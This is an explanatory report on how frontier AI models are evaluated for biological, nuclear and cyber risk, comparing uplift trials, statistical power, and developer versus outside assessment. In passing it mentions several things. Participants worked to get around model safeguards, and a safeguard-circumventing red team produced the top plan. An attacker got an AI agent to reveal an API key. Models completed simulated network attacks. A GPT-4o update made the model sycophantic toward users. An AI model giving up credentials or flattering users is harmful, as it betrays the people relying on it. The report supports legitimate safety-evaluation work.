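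Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it contained the key steps), completeness (whether it contained the practical details those steps require) and innovation. They didn't know who had used GPT-4, so their expectations about AI should not have affected the scores. They may sometimes have guessed, though, since people with the model tended to write longer answers. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult the participant found it.

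The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students used the ordinary version, and OpenAI saw them spend a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. A keyword search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. Because the two groups differed in both training and model, the trial could not show whether any larger gain among the experts came from asking better questions or from having a model that answered them.

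### What Gryphon supplied and what OpenAI supplied

Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, provided most of the biology expertise. Its specialists wrote the five tasks and the grading rubrics, and the firm also trained the participants and ran the ethics procedures. A Gryphon virologist with more than ten years' experience assessing dangerous research scored the answers, and a second outside expert confirmed the scores. OpenAI then checked the scores with an automated grader. A company that builds language models would struggle to do this work well, because a wrong answer about virology can look convincing to anyone who isn't a virologist.

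OpenAI supplied the version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, which no outsider could have obtained without its help. It also wrote the training material on how to get good answers from a language model and how to recognise invented ones. The company kept the model on restricted servers and opened access only during the experiment. The experts worked at a secure site without their phones. All 100 participants had passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. Each task concerned a different organism and process, so nobody could combine the answers into a plan for a weapon.

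Under this arrangement, Gryphon decided what counted as a good answer, while OpenAI published the analysis and the conclusion. Critics later focused on the analysis. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) noted that people will suspect a conflict of interest when a company pays for a study of its own model. He added that paying a nonprofit or a university to do the work doesn't by itself give researchers access to modified models like the one OpenAI used.

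### What OpenAI found

On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts with only the internet. The same comparison among students showed a difference of 0.25 points. Completeness scores were 0.82 points higher for experts with GPT-4 and 0.41 points higher for students with it. On the magnification and formulation tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it. OpenAI found no clear effect on innovation, time or perceived difficulty.

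None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". It was also unsure what the completeness scores meant, because language models write long, detailed answers, whereas people searching the web often don't write down everything relevant they find. GPT-4 may therefore have changed what participants recorded more than what they knew.

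Ordinary internet searches were also more useful than OpenAI had expected, and participants could find detailed instructions and troubleshooting advice that way. Since bioterrorism is rare even though this information is available, OpenAI suggested that the main obstacles are probably other things, such as getting access to a laboratory or acquiring the skills to work in one.

### What 25 people per group can show

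A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, usually less than 5% of the time. A study can fail to reach significance because the model doesn't help or because the study is too small to detect the help it gives. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect of a given size.

Power depends on the number of people and on how much their scores vary, which researchers measure with the standard deviation. The table shows the smallest true difference between two groups of equal size that a conventional test would detect 80% of the time.

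| People in each group | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 standard deviations |
| 25 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 0.5 |
| 175 | 0.3 |
| 394 | 0.2 |

With 25 people per group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. If scores on one task had a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure), the smallest detectable difference would be 1.6 points, nearly twice the average gain that OpenAI measured for experts. OpenAI tested only for improvement, which lowers that threshold to about 0.7 standard deviations. But it also applied a stricter standard because it was making many comparisons. If it corrected for all 50 combinations of measure, task and group, the threshold would rise to about 1.2 standard deviations.

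A gain too small for such a trial to detect reliably could still be dangerous. Suppose GPT-4 truly raised scores by half a standard deviation, enough to put an average user ahead of about 69% of the people with only the internet. A conventional statistical test with 25 people per group would miss this gain about six times in ten. Suppose also that scores follow a bell curve and that an answer is dangerous if it scores at least two standard deviations above the internet group's average. About 2.3% of people would reach that level without the model and 6.7% with it, nearly three times as many.

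A larger trial would help, but OpenAI had reasons beyond cost to keep this one small. Every participant learns something about biological threats, and repeating the test for each new model exposes a new group each time. OpenAI could also have accepted more false alarms, as developers can with quick automated tests. With a false-alarm rate of one in five, a single comparison with the same 25 people per group would have detected a gain of half a standard deviation about 80% of the time.

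OpenAI recognised the problem, writing that standard statistical methods aim to minimise false positives, whereas for a tripwire a false negative may be much more harmful. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a later pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, goes further and concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies. It favours describing in detail how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions can reveal why a model helps or fails, but a developer deciding on safeguards still needs some idea of how large the effect might be. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, makes the more modest recommendation that researchers state clearly what their study does and doesn't have enough power to show.

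### The argument over significance

Much of the early coverage treated "not significant" as "no effect". A forum post published soon after the study was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* on the viability of bioterrorism attacks, although average accuracy and completeness scores had risen in both groups.

In February 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test. The company had applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% cut-off by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, a result would count as significant only if it had less than a 0.1% probability of arising by chance. The correction is useful when researchers search through many effects with no particular expectation, because a few will look impressive by luck. But OpenAI had one obvious question, whether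 GPT-4 made people more accurate, and Marcus thought it should have combined the accuracy scores and run a single test.

OpenAI's footnote supports Marcus's arithmetic, stating that the difference would have been significant if the company had assessed only total accuracy and had not corrected for multiple comparisons. Combining the tasks helps because a participant's good and bad luck on separate tasks partly cancel out. It is less certain that OpenAI could justify making only that comparison, since it had measured five outcomes in two groups. Researchers can settle this beforehand by publicly registering their main comparison. Marcus called for a trial with more experts and a single preregistered test.

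His other statistical arguments are weaker. He noted that experts with GPT-4 were more likely to reach a high score on each of the five tasks, and compared this to five coin tosses all landing heads, which happens once in 32 attempts. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. A few stronger biologists in the GPT-4 group could have raised its results on every task. He also pointed out that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the high score on the formulation task, compared with one of the 25 without it. If five of the 50 would have reached that score with or without the model, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

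Even so, the footnote makes it hard to read the study as evidence that GPT-4 gave experts no help. OpenAI itself wrote that access to the research version "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats".

### Why a score of 8 caused concern

The high score in Marcus's examples was 8 out of 10, which OpenAI used as a marker of increased concern. OpenAI counted how many participants scored at least 8 on each task, because an average can hide the people who come close to success. If GPT-4 raised every answer from 3 to 4, the average would rise by a point without anyone coming close to a workable answer. If it raised one answer in five from 4 to 9, the average would rise by the same amount, but several people would be close to success.

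Only a 10 represented full success, but OpenAI reasoned that scores near 10 also deserved concern, so it used a cut-off of 8. On almost every task, more people scored at least 8 with GPT-4 than without it, but again the differences were not significant. OpenAI also tried a cut-off of 7, which gave similar results, and cut-offs of 9 and 10, which were of little use because very few people scored that high on any task except ideation.

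OpenAI had no evidence about how much more likely someone who scored 8 was to produce a weapon than someone who scored 6. The scoring method made the scores harder to interpret, because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for more advanced steps in that part of the answer. As Walsh pointed out, someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing, although the first person might be much closer to success.

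The study also lacked a rule for turning the count into a decision. OpenAI asked how to set tripwire thresholds in advance but did not answer the question. Without an answer, a developer can't say whether three more people above the marker should lead to further tests, new safeguards or nothing. A score of 8 could not serve as an alert threshold because OpenAI didn't know where the capability threshold was or how far below it that score would be.

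Forecasters have since tried to estimate part of the missing link. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts of what a strong result in a future laboratory trial would imply. Respondents thought a fivefold uplift would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is an opinion, but it gives developers a number to debate before the result comes in.

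### RAND's teams

The research organisation RAND had published a comparable study earlier the same month. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of three to plan an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. Four teams used only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 to 9.

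Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that chance could easily produce. Based on the published statistics, the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so RAND did not rule out a modest benefit. But the internet-only plans averaged only 3.5, and no team reached the 7 needed for a plan to count as satisfactory. An extra 0.8 points would have left the average plan far from workable, which is more reassuring about the models of 2023 than the lack of a statistically significant difference.

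The models' refusals limit how far RAND's result applies to a determined attacker. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users mostly went back to searching the web. The researchers noticed these difficulties and added a team skilled at getting around safeguards, which produced the highest-scoring plan in the study. However, only four experts graded that plan, and they did not hold the formal discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. The team's success also appeared, from its records, to come from reading academic papers carefully. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model.

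OpenAI saw signs of uplift and RAND did not. OpenAI suggested that this might be because its model did not refuse requests, its sample was larger and its tasks were different. Both studies tested models from 2023 and graded what participants wrote.

### From written answers to a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of what people can do in the laboratory. The researchers, most of them at the nonprofit Active Site, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use language models as well. Staff gave participants goals but no instructions for a series of tasks modelled on the production of a virus, and assessed their samples without knowing which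 group had produced them.

The models included Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added when they came out in August. All ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, compared with five people without them (6.6%). This difference is far too small to mean anything, and the trial had little statistical power. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculated that, with so few people succeeding, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

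Other results pointed to a modest benefit. In cell culture, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. People with models also got further through the tasks, and a higher share of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. It is still more useful to a developer, because it gives a rough upper limit on how much these models helped novices.

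A trial of computer-based tasks had very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also did better than experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. But models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

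Written tests may therefore overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the laboratory, who has to recognise contaminated cells and notice when an instruction is wrong. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But the trial may have understated what more practised users could achieve, because 40 per cent of the people with models never uploaded a photograph for help. However, those who used the models more heavily did no better in cell culture.

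A co-author reported for METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Nearly eight months passed between the first session and publication. If testing and decisions took eight months instead of the one month assumed in the warning formula's starting case, the warning would come almost two months after a model crossed the capability threshold. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The co-author proposed running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use for each release, and advised companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

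### Trials with newer models

Human trials were still rare in mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with one. Anthropic's trial had groups of eight to ten people, who spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. With nine people per group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more.

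Anthropic has since run trials with Claude Mythos Preview. The model's system card, published in April 2026, includes one trial on virology protocols and another on a catastrophic biological scenario. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in their virology protocols, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The newer model was more helpful for writing protocols, but this doesn't show what its users could do in a laboratory. No laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model appears to have been published.

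Developers also learn less of what they now need to know from trials of novices. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as able to help people make known biological weapons, so it now has to decide the harder question of whether they can help experts create new ones. MCNAIR reviewed the company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 and urged the company to run larger evaluations with human participants. METR warns in its account of the laboratory trial that studies with experts will be much harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define in novel research than in following an established protocol.

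## The case for assessment by the developer

Developers do most of the testing of their own models, and they argue that they should keep doing the main assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, sets out this position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The Forum sees three uses for outsiders: checking the developer's work, testing the model with different methods, and supplying expertise that the company lacks. But it says that outside assessments "do not replace" internal ones, because internal teams know their systems and how they developed them. It adds that few outside organisations can yet do this work rigorously and securely.

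The Forum represents the companies that outsiders would check, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion. But much of the argument is practical and doesn't depend on trusting the companies' motives.

### Testing before the model is finished

A developer can test a model from its first checkpoint, while an evaluator who first receives it a few weeks before release cannot. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes light tests that some companies run throughout training to look for "leading indicators", such as a benchmark score that departs sharply from the pattern of earlier models. Some developers have begun to build dashboards that show these figures in real time.

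Under the warning formula, more frequent testing could give the developer 2.5 more months of usable warning. In the starting case, with a test every three months, the developer had 5.3 months. Light tests every two weeks would raise that to 7.8 months. With hundredfold annual growth, the warning would rise from 0.7 months to 3.2. These figures assume that a quick test on an unfinished model is good enough to trigger the same alert. The Forum says that assessing models during training presents technical challenges that need more research.

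Some dangers also arise before release. A person with few resources can usually misuse a model only once it is widely available, so the developer can test for that risk close to the launch. The Forum treats three other abilities as more urgent: acting autonomously, deceiving the people who run the tests, and helping a sophisticated attacker who might steal the model during training. During internal deployment, the developer holds the records of what the model did for its staff. It also knows its own pace of research better than outsiders do, which matters for thresholds that depend on that pace.

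The developer is also best placed to elicit what a model can do. It has the version without refusals, can train the model further on the task, and has more computing power than any charity. Elicitation takes much trial and error. A tester might read a record of a failed attempt, find that the model gave up because a tool crashed, repair the tool and run the test again. An insider may get through several rounds in a day, while an outsider who has to ask the company for each repair or for a higher usage limit may manage only a few in the whole engagement. For a model near a threshold, the Forum says an assessment can take from a few days to a couple of weeks, sometimes including rounds of improved elicitation. Outsiders may be unable to repeat the work if it relies on secret techniques or on systems that the company can't share securely.

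A company with the means to elicit a model's capabilities well may still fail to do so, as the lapses Anthropic reported in 2024 showed. An outsider with less computing power but more patience could have done better on those tests.

### Acting on the result

An outside evaluator can recommend responses to a worrying test result, but only the developer can carry out most of them. The developer can tighten security for the rest of a training run, restrict which employees may use the model, or add safeguards before any internal deployment.

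For this reason, the Forum wants companies to name decision-makers with the authority to stop a launch or a training run, who formally accept responsibility for the remaining risk. If several teams share that responsibility, nobody may feel bound to act. Handing the main assessment to an outsider could create the same problem, since a company could treat a favourable report as permission to release and blame the evaluator if something went wrong. The evaluator would then be responsible for a model whose training, safeguards and users it did not control.

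### More outsiders, more ways to leak

The developer also has to protect what it shows to outsiders. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, could run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer could not take it back. Details of training methods would help competitors. Even a record of a successful test can be hazardous if it contains a working cyberattack or good advice on producing a pathogen. The Forum therefore recommends giving assessors only the information they need, and only after they have shown that they can protect it.

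As a rough illustration, suppose that each organisation with access has a 3% chance of a serious leak in a year (an invented figure), and that leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak in a year would rise from 3% with one organisation to about 26% with ten. This calculation treats all leaks as equally serious, although an evaluator that can only send questions to a model can't leak the model's weights.

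METR has had two security incidents that give this argument some support. In August 2026, METR disclosed that in March an attacker had stolen one of its API keys, a credential that lets software use a company's models. A researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently turned off its login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker asked an agent to reveal the key, then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use models heavily and produce many odd error messages. The developer had also donated the credits, so METR received no bill that would have shown the unusual use.

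The second incident, in May, came closer to exposing sensitive material. Attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models scanned METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up their credentials. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool for querying its database. A bug in the tool could have given outsiders access to unpublished evaluation data, which was supposed to come only from public models but mistakenly included some sensitive model output. An independent security researcher reported the bug. The attackers had tried the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or obtained any private data.

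The stolen key gave access only to models that were already public. To the best of METR's knowledge, the attackers reached no private models, hidden model reasoning, or confidential information about how companies train their systems. METR still called both incidents near-misses. METR's account is also a self-assessment, although an outside security firm confirmed its findings on the March theft.

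METR (2026) described its protections in February, a month before the theft. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename so staff can discuss it without naming the developer. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. METR also restricts most services to approved devices, monitors its systems for signs of an attack, and has its security tested and audited at least once a year. The March incident supports both sides of the argument. A researcher put a credential on a personal server, outside most of these protections, but that researcher had no sensitive access. In May, the separation of sensitive information failed because someone had put sensitive output in the wrong database. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems, and added spending alerts to keys where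 it can.

A more serious breach involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had limited to selected organisations because of its skill at cyberattacks. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a small group in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. UNN, a Ukrainian news agency citing Bloomberg's report, said one member had permission to use Anthropic's models through contract work evaluating them. The group guessed where Mythos was on the network, using details from a leak at another company. The intruders could use the model, but the reports don't suggest they obtained its weights.

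This is close to what the confidentiality argument predicts, but evaluators made up only a small part of the exposure. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a security executive's estimate that thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. Anthropic had also revealed that the model existed by leaving details of it in a public database. If a company can share a model that widely for commercial or defensive purposes, it is hard to justify refusing a few vetted evaluators solely because of the risk of leaks. The argument is stronger for weights and training methods, which the company doesn't share with customers. The confidentiality argument can also serve commercial interests, because information relevant to a model's risk may also be valuable to a competitor.

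### Could anyone else do the main assessment?

In a public online discussion in 2024, an Anthropic employee went further and doubted that any third party could yet carry out a full audit. The company had promised to seek comments from outside experts on its capability and safeguards reports, and to fund new evaluators. The employee therefore thought it was unfair for critics who wanted a full audit to accuse Anthropic of lacking ambition.

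Another participant objected that METR had said it was keen to try auditing, but had worked under a confidentiality agreement and without the access a proper evaluation required. Anthropic could give METR better access before release and let it publish its findings.

A METR employee then conceded part of Anthropic's point. METR was short of staff and couldn't promise thorough evaluations of every leading developer's models at short notice. It also didn't want the public to think it officially oversaw the companies and would warn them of any serious problem. But the employee thought evaluations were limited more by the companies' willingness to share access and information than by METR's capacity or expertise. METR could review a company's test plan, work through a checklist of good practice, or place an observer inside the company, all of which would take less work than a full evaluation.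 If METR missed an evaluation because it was short of staff, it would expect to say so publicly so that nobody blamed the company.

The two employees were partly talking about different things. A company could let an outsider check its methods even if nobody was capable of a full audit, so the Anthropic employee's doubt was a weak reason to withhold this more limited access.

Access has improved a good deal since then, though companies still decide whom to let in. For its review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy from Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, with some exclusions,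 according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. This arrangement resembles the observer role that METR's employee had suggested two years earlier.

Capacity has become a more serious limit as access has grown. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Yet its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. In a statement quoted in Häggström's *The situation we are in*, Barnes also said METR was struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments requested. Developers release new models every few weeks, and a single organisation in this position can't take over the main assessment of every one.

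### Making internal assessment credible

If developers continue to run the main assessment, they need to give other people reasons to believe it. The Forum reports that most frontier developers separate the team that assesses a model from the team that builds it. For some releases, companies also appoint reviewers who challenge the assessment team's assumptions and ask whether a different method would have changed the conclusion. Someone outside the assessment team may make the final decision, so that testers don't have to weigh their findings against a product deadline.

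Some developers write down their methods, scoring rules and statistical analysis before a test begins. This can prevent disputes like the one over OpenAI's biology study. The Forum warns that evaluators often discover a flaw in a test only when they run it, so a fixed plan can hinder them. A company could deal with this by publishing the original plan along with any changes and the reasons for them.

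OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group receives a scorecard of a model's risks and advises the company's leaders. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and their results. Outsiders can compare a card with earlier ones and with how the model behaves after release. But the company chooses what to include, and readers may not be able to tell if it left out an important test.

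These measures protect individual testers from some of the pressure, but everyone involved still works for the same company. Separating the assessment and development teams can also slow testing. The Forum suggests that the two teams work together to track leading indicators during training, and this closeness is part of what makes in-house testing fast.

### Release pressure

The main objection to self-assessment is that a company eager to release a model will test it too quickly or interpret the results too generously. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date in May. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The model was the company's first big opportunity to apply its Preparedness Framework. Testers fitted the evaluations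 into a single week, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. The team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that it had already tested. The company promised to allow more time in future.

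Nobody quoted in the report claimed that the tests had missed a dangerous ability, and employees had expected the model to pass. A week is also within the range the Forum later gave for a model near a threshold. It is more troubling that the leaders had set the date before they had the results. The fallback plan was a sensible precaution against a clearly bad result, but it would have helped less with an ambiguous one, which might have needed weeks of investigation. The team had already warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the findings.

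In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admitted in a later review, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, that staff had discussed this risk "for a while" but had no specific evaluations to track it before deployment. The admission shows that a developer can know about a problem and still release a model without testing for it. It doesn't prove that haste was to blame, and sycophancy is not one of the dangerous capabilities in OpenAI's framework.

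The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's automated research threshold bears more directly on early warning. In August Anthropic reported that it didn't believe its models had doubled the pace of its progress. It invited METR to examine the claim, and METR's researchers spent 11 weeks inside the company. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, their best estimate was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic itself declared the threshold met in November.

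This doesn't prove that release pressure distorted the August assessment. METR's estimate covered a later date, and its range included speeds well below the threshold. Anthropic's own estimates had also been rising. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also relied heavily on the company's internal test scores, training data and interviews with staff, which supports the claim that developers have the best evidence. But outsiders who saw that evidence gave a more worrying estimate than the company had in August. Anthropic redacted the most important parts from the public version, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so most readers cannot judge how well the evidence supports METR's estimate.

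## The case for outside specialists and government institutes

A developer that resisted every pressure to release early could still misjudge a model because its staff didn't know enough. People can ask a frontier model about virology, uranium enrichment, power grids or the habits of criminal hackers, and no company is likely to employ leading experts in all of those fields. In its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), OpenAI told the US standards agency that any single organisation would find it hard to hire world-class experts in every subject relevant to AI safety, and recommended working with outside groups that already employ them.

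Hiring more people would solve only part of the problem. A company may need an expert on one family of viruses for only a few weeks a year, which is too little work for a full-time job. A scientist who took the job full time would also lose touch with current laboratory practice, which is what made her useful. An outside group can keep that scientist busy by serving several developers. Some knowledge is also classified, and no matter how much a company pays, it can get that knowledge only by working with people who hold security clearances, in places where the government allows them to discuss it.

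### What specialists do at each stage

A threat scenario depends on a claim about what stops people today, and a non-specialist can easily get that claim wrong. In the hospital example, a software engineer might assume that beginners fail because they can't find a flaw in the network. Someone who has investigated real break-ins might know that beginners download ready-made tools for that step and fail later, when they try to move through the network unnoticed. A test of finding flaws would then measure the wrong skill. The AI Security Institute notes that detailed scenarios often require highly sensitive information about attackers and how they could cause harm, which is one reason for a government to do some of this work itself.

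Specialists then write tasks that test the step where people get stuck. In biology, that step is often a practical judgement, such as working out why a culture died, which a quiz on textbook facts would not test. The tasks also have to suit the actor in the scenario. If that actor is a novice, the British institute may take its prompts from recorded conversations between novices and models, because an expert's precise question could get a better answer than a novice's would.

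Evaluators also need a human baseline, the score that people get on the same test. A model that scores 40% is more worrying if working virologists score 20% than if they score 90%. To set a baseline, evaluators must decide which people to test, how long to give them, whether they may use the internet, and how to make sure they try. If bored experts make little effort, the baseline will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is.

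Specialists often write a rubric listing what a correct answer must contain, and a language model uses it to grade large numbers of answers. The British institute calibrates these automated graders against scores from human experts. Grading errors inflate the reported success rate most when good answers are rare. Suppose 5% of a model's answers would work, and the grader correctly judges 90% of both good and bad answers. It would rightly pass 4.5% of all answers and wrongly pass another 9.5%, so the reported success rate would be 14%, nearly three times the true rate.

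Finally, someone has to judge what a score means, a step missing from OpenAI's 2024 biology study. Specialists can't calculate the added risk either, but they can describe what a person who reached a given score would still lack. The British institute wants to eventually define, before testing, which results would place a model above a threshold.

Some specialists also probe a model without a fixed set of questions. This can reveal dangers that nobody thought to write a test for, but OpenAI warns that it covers many risks thinly and can't show how likely or severe any of them is. The British institute usually tries each scenario only once. OpenAI therefore uses the specialists' findings as the starting point for a larger test, and the specialists label the correct answers.

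### Biology: a few groups, several developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all reported results on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025. The test has 322 questions about practical problems in the virology laboratory, written so that a web search won't easily answer them. Working virologists who could use the internet averaged about 22% on questions chosen to suit their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%.

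o3's score of 44% would have looked like a failing mark without the virologists' scores for comparison. But novices could use o3, among other models, in Active Site's laboratory trial, and hardly any of them completed the core sequence of tasks. The test is therefore more useful for ruling out danger than for confirming it.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 names several other suppliers. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop long, multi-stage virology tasks, and the British firm Faculty worked on computational biology tasks. In 2024, Deloitte had taken over Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy behind OpenAI's study of that year. OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 also report evaluations by SecureBio.

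When several companies use the same few outside testers, readers can compare the companies' models on the same questions, and the testers can apply what they learn from one model to the next. But the companies also share the testers' mistakes. If SecureBio's virologists have misjudged which step stops a novice, every developer that relies on their test will misjudge it too, and the agreement between the developers' results will look like confirmation.

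The headline results of trials with people also depend on specialists' judgement, because someone has to decide whether what a participant produces would work. Musheno's primer for CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. The figure is easy to misread because odds are not probabilities. If one person in ten succeeded with the internet alone (an invented rate), 4.7 times the odds would mean that about one in three succeeded with the model.

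### Nuclear weapons: when the answers are secret

The argument that outside specialists know things a company doesn't is strongest for nuclear weapons. US law treats information about their design as secret unless the government has declassified it, even if a private person works it out independently. A company without cleared staff can't write an answer key for a test on this information. If its model gave a correct and dangerous answer, the staff might not recognise it.

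For this reason Anthropic went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Since April 2024, the agency's specialists have tested Anthropic's Claude models for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The government supplies the questions and the people who can judge the answers.

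The partnership has also produced a safeguard. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the NNSA and the department's national laboratories on a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that could be shared outside a classified setting, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. In preliminary tests, the classifier was correct about 96% of the time.

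That figure comes from prepared examples. Ordinary traffic is much harder to classify because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear physics has a harmless reason. Suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is dangerous and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. Anthropic would then need people to review the flagged conversations, and those reviewers would need some of the knowledge the company had sought from outside.

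Secrecy limits what anyone can learn from the tests. Anthropic doesn't publish the results, and according to its 2025 system cards, the NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company. Anthropic therefore has to take the agency's judgement largely on trust. In biology, by contrast, a developer can read the questions, rerun the test and dispute the grading.

Security clearance helps evaluators decide which actors to worry about. Musheno points out that a model can't supply enriched uranium or precision manufacturing, so it brings an ordinary person little closer to a nuclear weapon. It might help a state that already has scientists, industry and civilian reactors, because technical knowledge may be one of that state's remaining obstacles. Only people who know how weapons programmes succeed and fail can judge which advice would matter. Musheno wants the US testing centre to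 coordinate with the Energy Department and the national laboratories on tests for specific actors.

### Cyber: the British institute's simulated networks

In cybersecurity, evaluators can watch a model carry out the whole task. The British institute built a simulated company network, called a cyber range, in which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. A newer version of the model did so in six of ten in May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten.

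Small numbers of attempts make comparisons between models unreliable. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine combined successes by chance about 18% of the time. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the institute couldn't estimate the model's reliability precisely. But the successes did show that the model could finish the attack, which matters more for a warning because an attacker can try again.

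Small gains at each step also matter more over 32 steps than over ten. If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, a model would need about a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish all 32 in three attempts out of ten, and about 98.4% to finish in six out of ten. In real attacks, a failed step often doesn't end the attempt, because the model can go back and try another way.

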